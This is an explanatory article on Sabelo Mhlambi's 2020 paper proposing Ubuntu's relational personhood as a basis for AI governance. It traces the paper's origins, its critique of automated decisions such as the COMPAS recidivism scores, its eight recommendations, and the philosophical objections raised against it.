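# Sabelo Mhlambi's "From Rationality to Relationality": Ubuntu and AI governance

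## Ubuntu, personhood and the origins of the paper, to July 2020

"From Rationality to Relationality" is a paper on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) by Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist who was then a fellow at Harvard University's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. The Carr Center published it in July 2020 as number 2020-009 in its discussion paper series. Mhlambi argues that the harms AI does to people stem from a long-standing Western practice of defining a person by the capacity to reason. He proposes Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African moral philosophy in which one becomes a person through relations with others, as a basis for governing AI.

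University centres use discussion papers to circulate their fellows' research quickly, usually without journal peer review. The format let Mhlambi combine philosophy, colonial history and machine learning in one argument, but it also leaves readers to check more of the claims themselves.

By 2020 there was already a sizeable literature on software that treats people unfairly, to which *From Rationality to Relationality* added a claim about personhood. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where Mhlambi also had a fellowship, describes the harms of AI in its notice of the paper as "in essence violations of ubuntu's relational personhood". If a bank's software marks down applicants from a poor district, one could object that the scores are inaccurate, or that the bank distributes its loans unfairly, without needing a theory of persons. Mhlambi also claims that the people who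 built the software started from a wrong idea of what an applicant is, so his argument depends mostly on his account of personhood.

### What makes someone a person

Personhood is the status of being a person, with the rights, duties and dignity that usually come with it. Most philosophers who use the term distinguish it from being biologically human, and they have long disagreed about what it requires.

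One old view is that reason makes someone a person. Boethius, in the early sixth century, defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. At the end of the seventeenth century, John Locke defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection, able to recognise itself as the same self at different times and places. Immanuel Kant connected reason to dignity. In a passage that Kazim and Hanna quote at the start of an article on AI ethics, he holds that only morality has dignity, along with humanity in so far as humans are capable of morality. For Kant, that capacity depends on reason, because moral agents bind themselves by laws that their own reason gives.

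Treating these theories as a single Western view is a simplification, since Boethius was doing theology and Locke wanted to know what makes someone the same person over time. But each bases personhood on a capacity of the individual, which one could in principle look for without knowing anything about that individual's family, neighbours or history. This view, that the capacity to reason makes someone a person, is called rational personhood. In the abstract, most of which appears in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, Mhlambi writes that the development of AI "has depended on" this view. He adds that the view has always come with exclusions, a historical charge that needs to be examined separately.

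The other answer comes from a maxim in the Nguni languages, the southern African group that includes Zulu and Xhosa: *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". The maxim avoids circularity if "person" has two meanings, so that everyone is a person biologically but becomes one in a fuller, moral sense through others. *Ubuntu*, an introduction on Old Dominion University's website, explains the ethics in a similar way, saying that to be good is to become more human. It also draws a simpler point from the maxim, that people depend on their community to survive.

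The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave the best-known academic statement of the idea in 1984. Personhood, he wrote, is "not given simply because one is born of human seed". Tjabane (2025) quotes this line in *Artificial Selfhood and Communal Becoming* to ask whether an artificial general intelligence could ever qualify. Menkiti contrasted two ways of defining a person. A minimal definition names one feature, such as reason, will or memory, and counts whoever has it as a person. A maximal definition, which he found in African thought, includes a person's whole moral and social formation. On this view, personhood comes in degrees and nobody acquires it alone. A child starts with little of it and gains more by taking on and meeting obligations, and an adult can do this well or badly, or fail.

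In this line, Menkiti denies that human birth is enough for personhood but leaves open whether it is necessary. Tjabane's question arises from that gap, which also matters for Mhlambi, whose abstract begins by asking what it means for machines to show human-like abilities. If reason makes someone a person, a machine that reasons well has at least the beginnings of a claim to personhood. On Menkiti's account, the machine would have to take part in a community as a moral agent, which is much harder to show with a test score than reasoning is.

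### Which Ubuntu?

Relational personhood is the view that someone becomes a person, by degrees, through relations with and service to others. Mhlambi takes it from Ubuntu, a tradition with no single text or agreed formulation. Sotho-Tswana speakers call it *botho* and Shona speakers *hunhu*. The usual English translation is "humanness" or "humanity", but in *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, a February 2021 interview with BU Today, Mhlambi translated it as "becoming a person", which stresses a process. The etymology in his paper also stresses process. According to Wright (2020), in *Research summary* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the paper takes *ubu* to indicate a state of being and becoming, and *ntu* a person continuously coming to be. On this reading, an incomplete person becomes complete by serving the community, and can lose personhood and regain it.

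Thaddeus Metz, who has tried to turn Ubuntu into a precise moral theory, takes a different approach. He wants a principle that can answer the common complaints that Ubuntu is too vague, neglects individual freedom, and suits small traditional societies better than modern ones. In his version, people have dignity because of their *capacity* for community, meaning their ability to identify with others and act in solidarity with them.

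Whether personhood is an achievement or a capacity affects whom it protects. If it is an achievement, someone who has served others badly is less of a person, and it is unclear what protects an infant or an outcast. Metz's capacity protects nearly everyone from the start, but it makes the structure of his theory similar to Kant's, with a different capacity in place of reason. If Wright's summary is right, Mhlambi treats personhood as an achievement, yet his subtitle offers Ubuntu as a *human rights* framework. Human rights, as people ordinarily understand them, belong to everyone equally, and nobody can forfeit them by bad conduct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa* introduces the philosophy by contrasting its emphasis on communal existence with a Western emphasis on individual human rights. Combining Ubuntu with human rights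 therefore takes an argument, and Metz's article is one attempt to supply it.

Dorothea Gädeke points out that the word "relational" covers African, feminist and Chinese approaches, and possibly Marxist and Christian ones, and asks what they have in common. She compares Ubuntu with neo-republicanism, a strand of political theory that defines freedom as not being at the mercy of someone else's power. A critic of AI could object to surveillance on the ground that people are deeply dependent on one another, without drawing on southern African thought. To show that Ubuntu in particular is needed, Mhlambi has to draw something from it that these other approaches do not provide.

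*Beyond a buzzword* (2025), from the University of Cape Town, argues that much later writing on Ubuntu and AI fails at this step. It describes work that soundly diagnoses bias, privacy loss or the exclusion of African voices, then presents Ubuntu as a counterpoint and praises care, harmony and solidarity in general terms, without showing how any ethical decision would change. Mhlambi's paper can fairly be held to the same standard, although he wrote it five years earlier.

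### The terms of the critique

Mhlambi focuses mainly on automated decision-making systems, software that makes or recommends decisions about people. In the BU Today interview, he gives the examples of programs that advise judges on sentencing, rate job applicants' résumés and produce the credit scores that lenders use.

He places these systems in a long history using the term *coloniality*, which means the survival of colonial patterns of power and thought after formal colonial rule has ended. Sixty years after independence, a country's trade, school curriculum or idea of an educated person can still follow patterns the colonisers set.

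Surveillance capitalism, a term Shoshana Zuboff made famous in a 2019 book, is a business model in which companies record people's behaviour to predict and influence it for profit. Jooste (2021), in *Surveillance capitalism as white world-making*, describes it as a logic of accumulation that claims human experience "as free raw material". Data colonialism, an idea from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, is the taking of data from people and communities in ways said to resemble the colonial extraction of resources. Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research*, say their work has something in common with other critical approaches, including Zuboff's.

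Surveillance capitalism and data colonialism can describe the same phone app, but they place it differently in history. One can treat surveillance capitalism as a recent change in business that better regulation might reverse. Anyone who speaks of data colonialism claims that it continues several centuries of dispossession, and that claim needs historical evidence as well as evidence about apps. Wright reports that Mhlambi uses both ideas (he tends to write "data coloniality" for the second) and traces both to a decision to put the individual first.

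### How the argument took shape

Mhlambi came to this subject as an engineer. The Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *Sabelo Mhlambi*, a speaker's biography from 2020, credits him with more than a decade of building large software systems, including language processing for African languages, content recommendation systems and open-source tools against censorship. A recommendation system typically records what people look at and predicts what they will look at next, so he had worked close to the techniques his paper criticises.

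Mhlambi became a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center in 2018. An interview from that year, *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Sabelo Mhlambi* (Weil 2018), describes work far from the paper's later thesis. His main project was a software library that let Android phones exchange messages over Bluetooth and WiFi without an internet connection. The networks were small (he estimated about eight devices when using one form of WiFi), and he was looking for ways to chain them together. He was also trying to make machine learning cheaper. At the mapping company Mapbox, he had moved the drawing of map images from graphics processors to ordinary cloud servers, which cut costs about sevenfold at similar performance. He hoped the same infrastructure would work for machine learning, but told Weil that this was a guess.

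Mhlambi was already concerned about bias in AI, and he suggested that some of it might arise because people in the global South could not afford to take part in building AI. He had been struck by the first symposium of Black in AI, a network of Black researchers, where the biggest complaint among more than 200 participants was the lack of computing resources. Cheaper computing would address that problem without any challenge to Kant's philosophy.

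Ubuntu also plays a small part in the 2018 interview. Mhlambi described it as a philosophy in which an individual owes a debt to society and people with power must use it to build society up. Since computer scientists have power, he said, they should use it to empower others. In the interview he treated Ubuntu as an ethic for engineers and did not connect it with a theory of what persons are or with a fault in Western thought. His remarks on privacy also concerned power. Working with maps had persuaded him that people need a right to be anonymous, "to not be mapped", because location data could help the powerful persecute marginalised groups. By 2020, according to Wright, he was arguing that surveillance also cuts the individual off from the community and weakens both.

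The Carr Center for Human Rights Policy then named Mhlambi in its first group of Technology and Human Rights Fellows, the 2019 cohort, though BU Today dates his fellowship from 2018 to 2020. His listed project was "Machine Learning for Development in Sub-Saharan Africa", a title closer to his work as an engineer in 2018 than to his 2020 paper.

The first public sign of the change is a talk Mhlambi gave in August 2019 to the world congress of IFLA, the international federation of library associations. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention* records that he derived guidelines for AI from Ubuntu, which he was now applying to the rules for the product rather than the conscience of the programmer. He reasoned that humans are interconnected and need cooperation to maintain social harmony, so society needs standards to preserve its wellbeing as AI automates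 more of what humans do. Taken alone, this reasoning is still about as general as the writing that the University of Cape Town complains of, since many ethical traditions would endorse cooperation and wellbeing.

Personhood became central in February 2020. On 5 February Mhlambi was on the programme of a University of São Paulo event, and the speaker page, IEA-USP's *Sabelo Mhlambi*, describes his research as proposing a new ethical framework for governing AI. He had a talk at the University of Toronto on 26 February, and its abstract resembles an early draft of the paper's. In that abstract, the University of Toronto Centre for Ethics' *The Moral Limitations of Rationality and Their Implications* (2020), Mhlambi traces the wish to build thinking machines to a Western view of persons as rational and autonomous. He argues that this view shaped Western economic, political and social structures,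 which in turn shape how people make and use AI. He planned to follow the role of reason from the logic machines of Ramon Llull, a medieval Majorcan philosopher who tried to generate truths by mechanically combining concepts, through Alan Turing's "thinking machines" to present-day automated decisions.

The July abstract repeats much of this, including the description of machine learning as "uncritical imitation" of the patterns in its data. It also names colonialism, racism and sexism, which the Toronto abstract does not mention, although the talk was to include examples from postcolonial African philosophy. In February the main criticism of the Western view of the person was that it was too narrow. The July abstract adds that this view helped to deny some people full standing as persons.

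In the Toronto abstract of February, Mhlambi wrote that rationality leads to discrimination when it lacks the context "that comes from knowing the other". This claim about knowledge may be the easiest version of the argument to defend, though the published paper arguably moved beyond it. A lender who scores strangers from a spreadsheet will miss things that their neighbours could have explained, and one can accept this while still believing, with Locke, that reason makes the person. The July thesis is about what persons are, and accepting it means rejecting Locke's view. Evidence that automated systems discriminate supports the February claim fairly directly, but it supports the July thesis only with further argument, because a bad decision made for lack of context is compatible with either account of personhood.

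In May 2020, before the paper was published, the writer David Weinberger interviewed Mhlambi for People + AI Research, a Google group that studies how people and AI systems work together. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A*, Mhlambi said that Ubuntu's commitment to equity and empowerment will often slow the development of AI, because looking for fairness and consensus takes time. "But that's fine", he went on; the focus should be the dignity of everyone whom the AI affects. This is more specific than the standards he had called for in 2019. It could also put a company at a measurable disadvantage, since a developer who waits for the people affected to agree will release later than a competitor who does not. It also raises the question of what the developer should do if those people never agree.

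## The paper's case that AI harms come from defining persons by reason

Mhlambi's argument starts with the philosophy of the person and ends with the credit score. The paper's abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, covers most of it in a few sentences. The full argument has five steps.

1. Western thinkers treat reason as the essence of a person.
2. On that ground, people with power deny others "full person status". Colonised peoples, enslaved people and women are the obvious cases.
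3. These exclusions shape whole institutions. Mhlambi writes of free markets "built on colonialism's forced markets", of an individualism that coloniality imposed, and of racism and sexism as social hierarchies.
4. The institutions shape the data that AI systems learn from, how people build the systems and what the systems do, so the AI industry reproduces the old exclusions.
5. Because machines look rational, people overlook that machine learning copies discriminatory patterns in its data, and they underrate the part that inequality plays in the results.

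Few people who study algorithmic bias would dispute the fourth step. The second is a historical claim, and good evidence supports it. Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot deliberate, and in 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used that doctrine at Valladolid to defend the conquest of the Americas. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, makes a parallel case, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argues that once Europeans stopped defining themselves through Christianity, they defined the human against a "subhuman other", a distinction that served to justify colonialism and slavery.

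But Sepúlveda's opponent at Valladolid, Bartolomé de las Casas, answered that Indigenous Americans were plainly rational, and in 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft defended women's rights by arguing that women have reason too. Both used something like step one, the idea that reason makes the person, to attack the exclusions in step two. Those exclusions also depended on the false claim that the excluded people reasoned badly. One could therefore argue that greed and prejudice caused the harm and that philosophy was used to excuse it. A defender of Mhlambi would answer that any test of reason needs people to judge it, and that for centuries the judges were European men who profited when others failed.

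Mhlambi connects this history to computing by tracing a line from Llull to Turing, which he planned to present in his talk at the University of Toronto. Llull's device was a set of concentric discs with letters that stood for attributes of God, such as goodness and greatness. The user turned the discs to combine the letters, and Llull hoped the results would convert Muslims and Jews by reason alone. In 1950 Turing asked whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation.

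The line suits the older kind of AI, in which programmers wrote out logical rules, better than it suits machine learning. A system that learns from past loans deduces nothing from first principles, and Mhlambi himself calls what it does "imitation". Turing's test also fits poorly, since a machine passes it by how it comes across to a person. The argument seems to rely on reason both as the ideal that the founders of AI pursued and as a reputation that machines have whether or not they reason.

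### Five critiques of automated decisions

Wright counts five critiques of AI in the paper, and Steen (2025) lists the same five in *Digital technology for people*. Designers often exclude people from marginalised communities. Bias enters when designers collect data and select features, the measured characteristics on which a system bases its output. They tend to think of technology as neutral and miss the many relationships that make up a society. Their systems can turn data into a commodity, and can centralise data and resources in a few hands.

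The first and third critiques often describe the same failure. Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka (2024), in *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics*, relay a case from an ethnography of elder care in Japan. A robot was supposed to lead residents in exercises, but they joined in only when a staff member stood there imitating it. The staff had previously designed and led the exercises themselves, and anyone who had asked them would have learned that the residents were responding to a person they knew. Still, an engineer could accept this lesson, and most of Mhlambi's list, as design advice without holding any view about what makes someone a person. Only the third critique comes close to requiring such a view.

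Surveillance capitalism and data colonialism provide the historical background for the critiques of commodification and centralisation. Wright's example of surveillance capitalism is predictive policing, software that forecasts crime, which in his account reduces people to data points and treats them as separate from their community. (Many such programs forecast places, so the complaint about them would have to be that they treat a neighbourhood as a statistic.) For data colonialism, Wright reports an analogy with the industrial revolution. Britain's new productive capacity created a need for new markets, and colonisers in southern Africa created demand for technology in the name of progress. Similarly, a surplus of data now creates a need for data markets, and companies collect more of it in the name of computing. The analogy adequately explains why companies collect data, but the motive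 it describes is commercial, and a company can have that motive without believing anything about reason.

### The dispute over recidivism scores

The best-known case of a criminal risk score was four years old when Mhlambi's paper appeared, but it set the terms people still use to argue about algorithmic fairness.

In May 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues published *Machine Bias* at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. They obtained the risk scores that COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe, had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score, against 28.0% of Black defendants.

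Northpointe replied that its scores meant much the same thing for both groups. In ProPublica's figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. Both sides' figures were roughly right. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that predicts imperfectly cannot be fair in both senses at once.

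For example, suppose there are two groups of 300 people, and in both groups 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 30% of people with a low score do. In the first group, 200 people score high and 100 score low. Of the 150 who do not reoffend, 80 had a high score, or 53%. In the second group, 100 people score high and 200 score low. Of the 180 who do not reoffend, 40 had a high score, or 22%. Each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, yet people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high score in the first group.

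Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this barely changed the gap in false alarms. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did (67% against 65%). A formula that used only age and number of past convictions did about as well. These results give some support to Mhlambi's fifth step, since courts were paying for what looked like expertise.

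The COMPAS case fits the third critique less neatly. None of the questionnaire's 137 items was about race, but it asked whether a parent had gone to jail and how many of the defendant's friends took illegal drugs. Its designers therefore considered the defendant's relationships, but counted them as risks that the defendant carried. Mhlambi could fairly say that this is individualism at its purest. But that reply would mean that adding social information to a system does not make it relational in his sense.

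### Would biased data be enough?

The Broward County figures don't show what Northpointe's staff thought a person was. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes an imaginary bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap exists because discrimination in schools, housing and work has left the minority worse off in income, assets, education and credit history, and it disappears when those factors are controlled for. The same data would produce the same refusals whether the bank's programmers were Kantians or adherents of Ubuntu.

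*Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), which draws on Mhlambi, has the same difficulty. The study sent 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. Most asked for a story about a character with one of twelve names. "Nompilo Tshuma" woke up in a poor area and drew strength from her family's sacrifices, while a character called "Schalk", an Afrikaner man's name, had a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join. McKenna and Tshuma trace the deepest form of the problem to the individualist idea of a person, which they believe also supported colonialism.

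Yet the mechanism they describe is statistical. A model produces likely text, and English-language writing from the global North dominates its training data. They also interpret the African characters' communal obligations as a Western view of African life. That may be right, but the same theory would also have explained the result if the models had written those characters as solitary planners. The study is small and exploratory, as they acknowledge, and its evidence for a pattern of stereotypes is much stronger than its evidence for the pattern's philosophical origin.

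Biased data cannot account for every harm either. Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do* describes Australia's "robo debt" scheme. From 2016, the government averaged welfare recipients' incomes over time and sent automated debt letters to those it judged to have been overpaid. The method went wrong for people with contract, part-time or precarious work. The fault lay in the averaging rule, which officials had based on the assumption that a normal person earns a steady wage. This is much as Mhlambi would expect, although the assumption was about employment and had little to do with reason.

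AI's harms also have rival explanations. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure (2024)* summarises Yarden Katz's history of the field, in which AI at first developed mainly for military purposes and within the American military-industrial complex. Katz also gives "white universalism" a founding role, which partly supports Mhlambi's case. But if armies and their contractors set the direction of research, their funding can explain much of what AI became.

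### Birhane's version and the problem of "the West"

Abeba Birhane, then a researcher at University College Dublin, made a similar argument around the same time. Birhane and Cummins (2019) called for a relational ethics in *Algorithmic Injustices*, seven months before Mhlambi's paper came out. Birhane (2021) developed the idea in *Algorithmic injustice*, proposing a shift "from rational to relational" and citing Mhlambi for the claim that an AI industry grounded in rationality reproduces discrimination.

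Birhane puts more weight on knowledge than on personhood. She traces a rationalist worldview through Plato, Descartes and Newton, and objects that it makes knowing "a distant act", which data scientists repeat when they strip data of its context. She draws on Ubuntu, but also on Black feminist thought, cognitive science and complexity science. She also rejects the phrase "bias in, bias out", because it reduces historical injustice to a fault in a dataset and implies that a correct dataset would end the problem. A face recognition system that worked equally well on everyone could still help a government watch the people it already mistreats. This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks cleaner data would be enough, and it doesn't depend on a theory of persons.

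*Against Relationality* (St. Johns, 2023) replies to Birhane and does not discuss Mhlambi. St. Johns grants that scholars have established a long link between Western rationality and colonialism, but points out that many of those scholars were Western, including Hannah Arendt, Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. "Lived experience", which Birhane wants at the centre of ethics, also has Western roots in the work of the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, and the right-wing writer Ernst Jünger used it to glorify war. St. Johns adds that statistics can serve marginalised people, since without them nobody could show that Black women face the highest rate of pregnancy complications.

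The point about lived experience does little harm to Mhlambi's argument, which does not rest on it. The point about statistics is a useful warning to both, since the ProPublica team found the disparity in Broward County by counting. The objection that "the West" is not one tradition applies most directly to Mhlambi, whose abstract refers to "the traditional Western view". Birhane concedes that the line between rational and relational thought is fuzzy. In *Relationality and rationality in Confucian and Western traditions of thought*, Qin and Nordin claim only that rationality is dominant in "many" Western communities of practice, which is easier to defend.

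Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, defend Birhane with a more precise contrast. They describe much Western relational thought, including Simone de Beauvoir's account of the self as both a subject and an object for others, T. M. Scanlon's theory of what people owe one another, and the feminist ethics of care. They argue that in most of it the individual comes first and then enters into relations, whereas in African relational ethics the relations are inseparable from the self. If they are right, Mhlambi could refer to Western individualism instead of "Western rationality".

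The change would weaken his argument, because someone can be an individualist without defining persons by reason. Jeremy Bentham, a Western individualist, thought a being matters morally if it can suffer. Scoring defendants to reduce crime at the lowest cost owes more to his tradition than to Kant's. A Kantian could use the idea of rational personhood, which Mhlambi blames for the harm, to object that COMPAS judges a defendant by what similar people did and so ignores the defendant's own capacity to choose.

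Mhlambi's best reply is probably that biased data is the fourth step in his own account, so it doesn't compete with his explanation. He told BU Today that unless people examine how historic systems of inequality persist, AI "will always reproduce the inequities". On this reading, it doesn't matter what a programmer at Northpointe or a bank believes. Older ideas about who counts as a person helped determine who could own land, attend school or avoid arrest, and the data records the outcome. The same ideas may also explain why a court wants a number for each defendant and doesn't ask what has happened to the defendant's neighbourhood, which biased data doesn't explain.

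This reply answers the objection about data, but it makes the theory of persons a distant cause, one of several that include profit, war and prejudice. Showing that the theory contributed more than the other causes would require comparing institutions that use similarly unequal records but hold different ideas of a person. Birhane offers no such comparison, and neither Wright nor Steen reports one in Mhlambi's paper.

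## The paper's relational alternative, its recommendations and the objections

Someone can reject Mhlambi's history of AI and still accept his remedy. Ubuntu's merit as a standard for judging credit scores depends much more on what it requires of lenders than on whether Kant's philosophy influenced the scores.

Mhlambi's etymology of *ubuntu* stresses becoming a person, a process that is "oriented towards cosmic unity and creative purpose" in the wording that Accel AI's *Introduction to Ubuntu Collectivism Theory Applied to AI Ethics* quotes. On this reading, personhood isn't a fixed trait, because people have to maintain it. Reason still has a place, but Mhlambi calls it "a product of relationality", so someone who considers only himself is already reasoning badly.

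Wright lists three linked standards by which conduct counts towards personhood: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. People say *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person", of someone who commits a crime against any of them. The wrongdoer is still biologically human and can regain the lost standing. Failing to help also counts, and Mhlambi cites a proverb about a man who passed a hut that others were building and did not tie a knot. The ethic therefore requires more than avoiding harm, which matters for a company whose data could help people.

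Wright argues that surveillance violates personhood by taking away people's privacy, and with it their dignity, and by separating them from their community. Algorithmic bias that marginalizes a community also violates the standards, and here it is the wrongdoer's personhood that is in question. Wright adds that the wrongdoer could be a machine. Metz would instead blame the people responsible for the machine, such as whoever made a self-driving car that is not disposed to stop for pedestrians, or whoever allowed it on the street knowing how it was made.

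Mhlambi links personhood to human rights. In a line quoted in Accel AI's *Comparative analysis*, he argues that personhood "must be extended to all human beings", because each person's personhood depends on everyone else's. Individuals also have duties to add to the public good, affirm everyone's dignity, repair breaks in harmony and help create conditions in which all can thrive. Leaders have power only by the consent of the people they govern, which Mhlambi takes to rule out concentrations of power in an elite.

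### The eight recommendations

Accel AI lists eight recommendations from near the end of the paper. Mhlambi seldom specifies in that list who should act, so the middle column of the table below names the bodies with the power to carry them out. The harms in the table are mostly those in his five critiques. Accel AI phrases the third critique as the worsening of unequal power.

| Recommendation | Who could carry it out | Harm it answers |
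|---|---|---|
| Address the climate damage of the cloud computing behind automated decisions | Cloud companies, environmental regulators | Damage to nature, which the five critiques leave out |
| Involve the most disenfranchised people from the start of a technology's creation | Developers and their funders | Exclusion from design and, indirectly, bias |
| Use the data behind automated decisions for the public good | Companies and public bodies that hold data | Commodification |
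| Make data public while protecting privacy and promoting wellbeing | Data holders, legislators | Centralisation |
| Treat community data as intellectual property that can be licensed to online platforms or revoked | Legislators, courts, the communities | Commodification and data colonialism |
| Fund technical training for the most disenfranchised | Governments, foundations, companies | Exclusion and centralisation |
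| Let users directly shape the recommendations they receive from algorithms | Platforms | Unequal power |
| Tailor companies' recommendations to agreed social ideals based on dignity and cohesion | Platforms, and whoever agrees on the ideals | Unequal power and loss of harmony |

The paper is about automated decisions, but its recommendations include surprisingly little about them. None gives a defendant or a loan applicant an appeal, an explanation or an independent audit, and none deals directly with bias in the data or in the choice of features. At most, they offer someone kept in jail because of a risk score the prospect that a wider group of people will design the next system.

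The proposal on community data is the most original of the eight. It would need new law in most countries, because copyright generally doesn't protect bare facts such as where people travel or what they buy. It is also in tension with the proposal to make data public. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) shows how a licence can reconcile the two. Its example, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, keeps data open but varies the conditions with the user's location and level of development, and includes obligations to share benefits. A licence doesn't settle who may sign for a community, though, and revoking it does little about a model that a company has already trained on the data.

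The last two recommendations can also conflict. If a user likes a feed full of insults aimed at a neighbouring ethnic group, giving users control means leaving the feed alone, but promoting social cohesion means changing it, so somebody has to decide which takes priority.

According to Wright, Mhlambi ends with what an Ubuntu internet would look like. The recommendations suggest that it would include platforms that hold data on terms a community can withdraw, feeds that users can steer, and shared ideals for what an algorithm promotes. Mhlambi also criticises the pursuit of speed, so an Ubuntu internet could presumably be slower. In Accel AI's account of this criticism, similarity creates speed but reduces diversity, encloses people in filter bubbles and may lead to discrimination.

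Mhlambi makes other demands in interviews and talks. In the interview that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) quoted, he said that building AI fairly will take time, and none of the paper's eight recommendations requires consensus before release. He told Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, that Facebook, Amazon and Google keep people in the global South dependent on their products and infrastructure. According to Wright's summary of a Stanford seminar, he said the way forward had to begin with nations' economic independence. That is a much larger programme than the eight recommendations, only some of which, such as training, would reduce this dependence.

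### A credit score judged two ways

This hypothetical example is not Mhlambi's. A lender in Durban scores people using their mobile-money records. Customers who regularly send money to a relative who is in default fail to repay 20% of their own loans, compared with 10% for other customers. The lender refuses to lend to anyone in the first group. All its customers, including the relatives, agreed to this use of their records, and the percentages stay about the same from year to year.

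The system passes if it is judged by individual consent and accuracy. South African law requires somewhat more. Novazi discusses the country's data protection act alongside the European Union's in work on automated decisions in fields such as banking. The South African act restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling, including profiles of creditworthiness. Where it allows such decisions, the lender will often have to explain the underlying logic and let the applicant respond. An applicant might then be told, truthfully, that she was refused the loan because she supports her cousin, and the refusal could still stand.

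The system fails by Mhlambi's standards. It penalises people for helping a relative in trouble, a clear case of service to others, and gives them a reason to stop or to hide it, which damages social harmony. Of every 100 people refused, 80 would have repaid, and others depend on them, so the refusals hold back social progress. Dignity suffers because the lender judges an applicant by someone else's debts. A liberal with a decent theory of fairness might also object to the system, so the example contrasts Mhlambi's standards only with consent and accuracy, not with everything individualists believe.

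But what should the lender do instead? Suppose the two groups are the same size, everyone borrows the same amount for a year, defaulters repay nothing, and the lender only needs to break even. If it charges the groups separately, helpers pay 25% interest, because the 80 in every 100 who repay must cover all 100 loans. The other group pays 11.1%. With a single rate, 15% of all loans fail and everyone is charged 17.6%.

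The three standards count against refusal, but they don't clearly show which of these two schemes is better. A single rate spreads the burden, which fits harmony. But the other customers, some of them poor, then pay 6.5 percentage points more because of strangers' debts, and they can appeal to dignity too. Wright calls the standards interdependent and reports no order of priority among them. Mhlambi would probably say that the people affected should decide together. The lender would then need a rule for what happens if they can't agree.

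A relational approach can also permit disclosure that individual consent would rule out. Suppose a savings club votes to open its members' borrowing records to one another, and one member refuses. If individual consent decides, her records stay closed. Van Norren (2020), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, holds that Ubuntu favours transparency to the group over individual privacy, which points towards opening them. Mhlambi, also drawing on Ubuntu, treats the loss of privacy as a loss of dignity and might side with the member.

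### Rights for someone who is "not a person"

On Mhlambi's account, a swindler who ruins his neighbours is "not a person". He still has a right to a fair trial, so personhood, which he can lose, seems a poor basis for that right.

Basing the swindler's rights on his being biologically human would protect him, but relational personhood would then have nothing to do with his rights. Metz's version of Ubuntu offers a better reply. In a passage quoted in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he defines human rights violations as grave disrespect for people's *capacity* for communal relationship. The swindler has abused that capacity but still has it. To use this reply, Mhlambi would have to give the capacity priority over achieved personhood, and calling someone "not a person" would become a severe criticism with no effect on their rights.

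A third reply stays closer to Mhlambi's own words. If personhood "must be extended" to everyone, the duty falls on those who extend it. If a judge's own personhood depends on how she treats others, she damages it by treating the swindler as nothing. His rights then rest on her duties, so he can't forfeit them by his conduct. South African law offers some support. When the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in *S v Makwanyane* (1995), several judges invoked ubuntu on behalf of people convicted of murder. But the main judgment relied on the rights to life and dignity and on the ban on cruel punishment, so ubuntu may not have been decisive.

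This third reply seems the best, but it leaves a practical danger. Mhlambi's case against rational personhood gets much of its force from the fact that powerful men decided who counted as rational. Somebody also has to decide who has served the community. A government could build software to score citizens on their service, and recent immigrants, loners and people who quarrel with their chief would probably score badly. Africa Portal warns against assuming that everything called Ubuntu is socially and politically progressive. To be safe, a rights framework based on Ubuntu would need an explicit rule that no court, agency or algorithm may turn the judgement "not a person" into a legal status.

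### Is Ubuntu definite enough, and how African is it?

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, argues that anyone who offers Ubuntu as an alternative ethics for AI should be able to list its principles clearly. He finds existing attempts too generic. Arthur Gwagwa and colleagues name solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, and Yilma sees little evidence that solidarity or consensus is unique to Africa. In a 2021 resolution on AI, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed "communitarian ethos" as if it were distinct from Ubuntu, which it also listed. The resolution also included freedom from discrimination, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already covers.

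Mhlambi's standards are open to the same objection. The Universal Declaration begins with human dignity, and its preamble commits the United Nations to promoting "social progress". So only harmony, of the three standards, sounds distinctive, and it is also the one a government could most easily use to silence people who complain.

Yilma also examined the AI strategies that five African countries (Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda) had published in English, along with several continental initiatives. Only Benin's drew on Ubuntu, and it did so indirectly, without explaining how it applies to AI. This is good evidence that governments have not adopted Ubuntu, but weaker evidence that they couldn't. There is also no reason to expect Egypt to base its policy on a southern African maxim.

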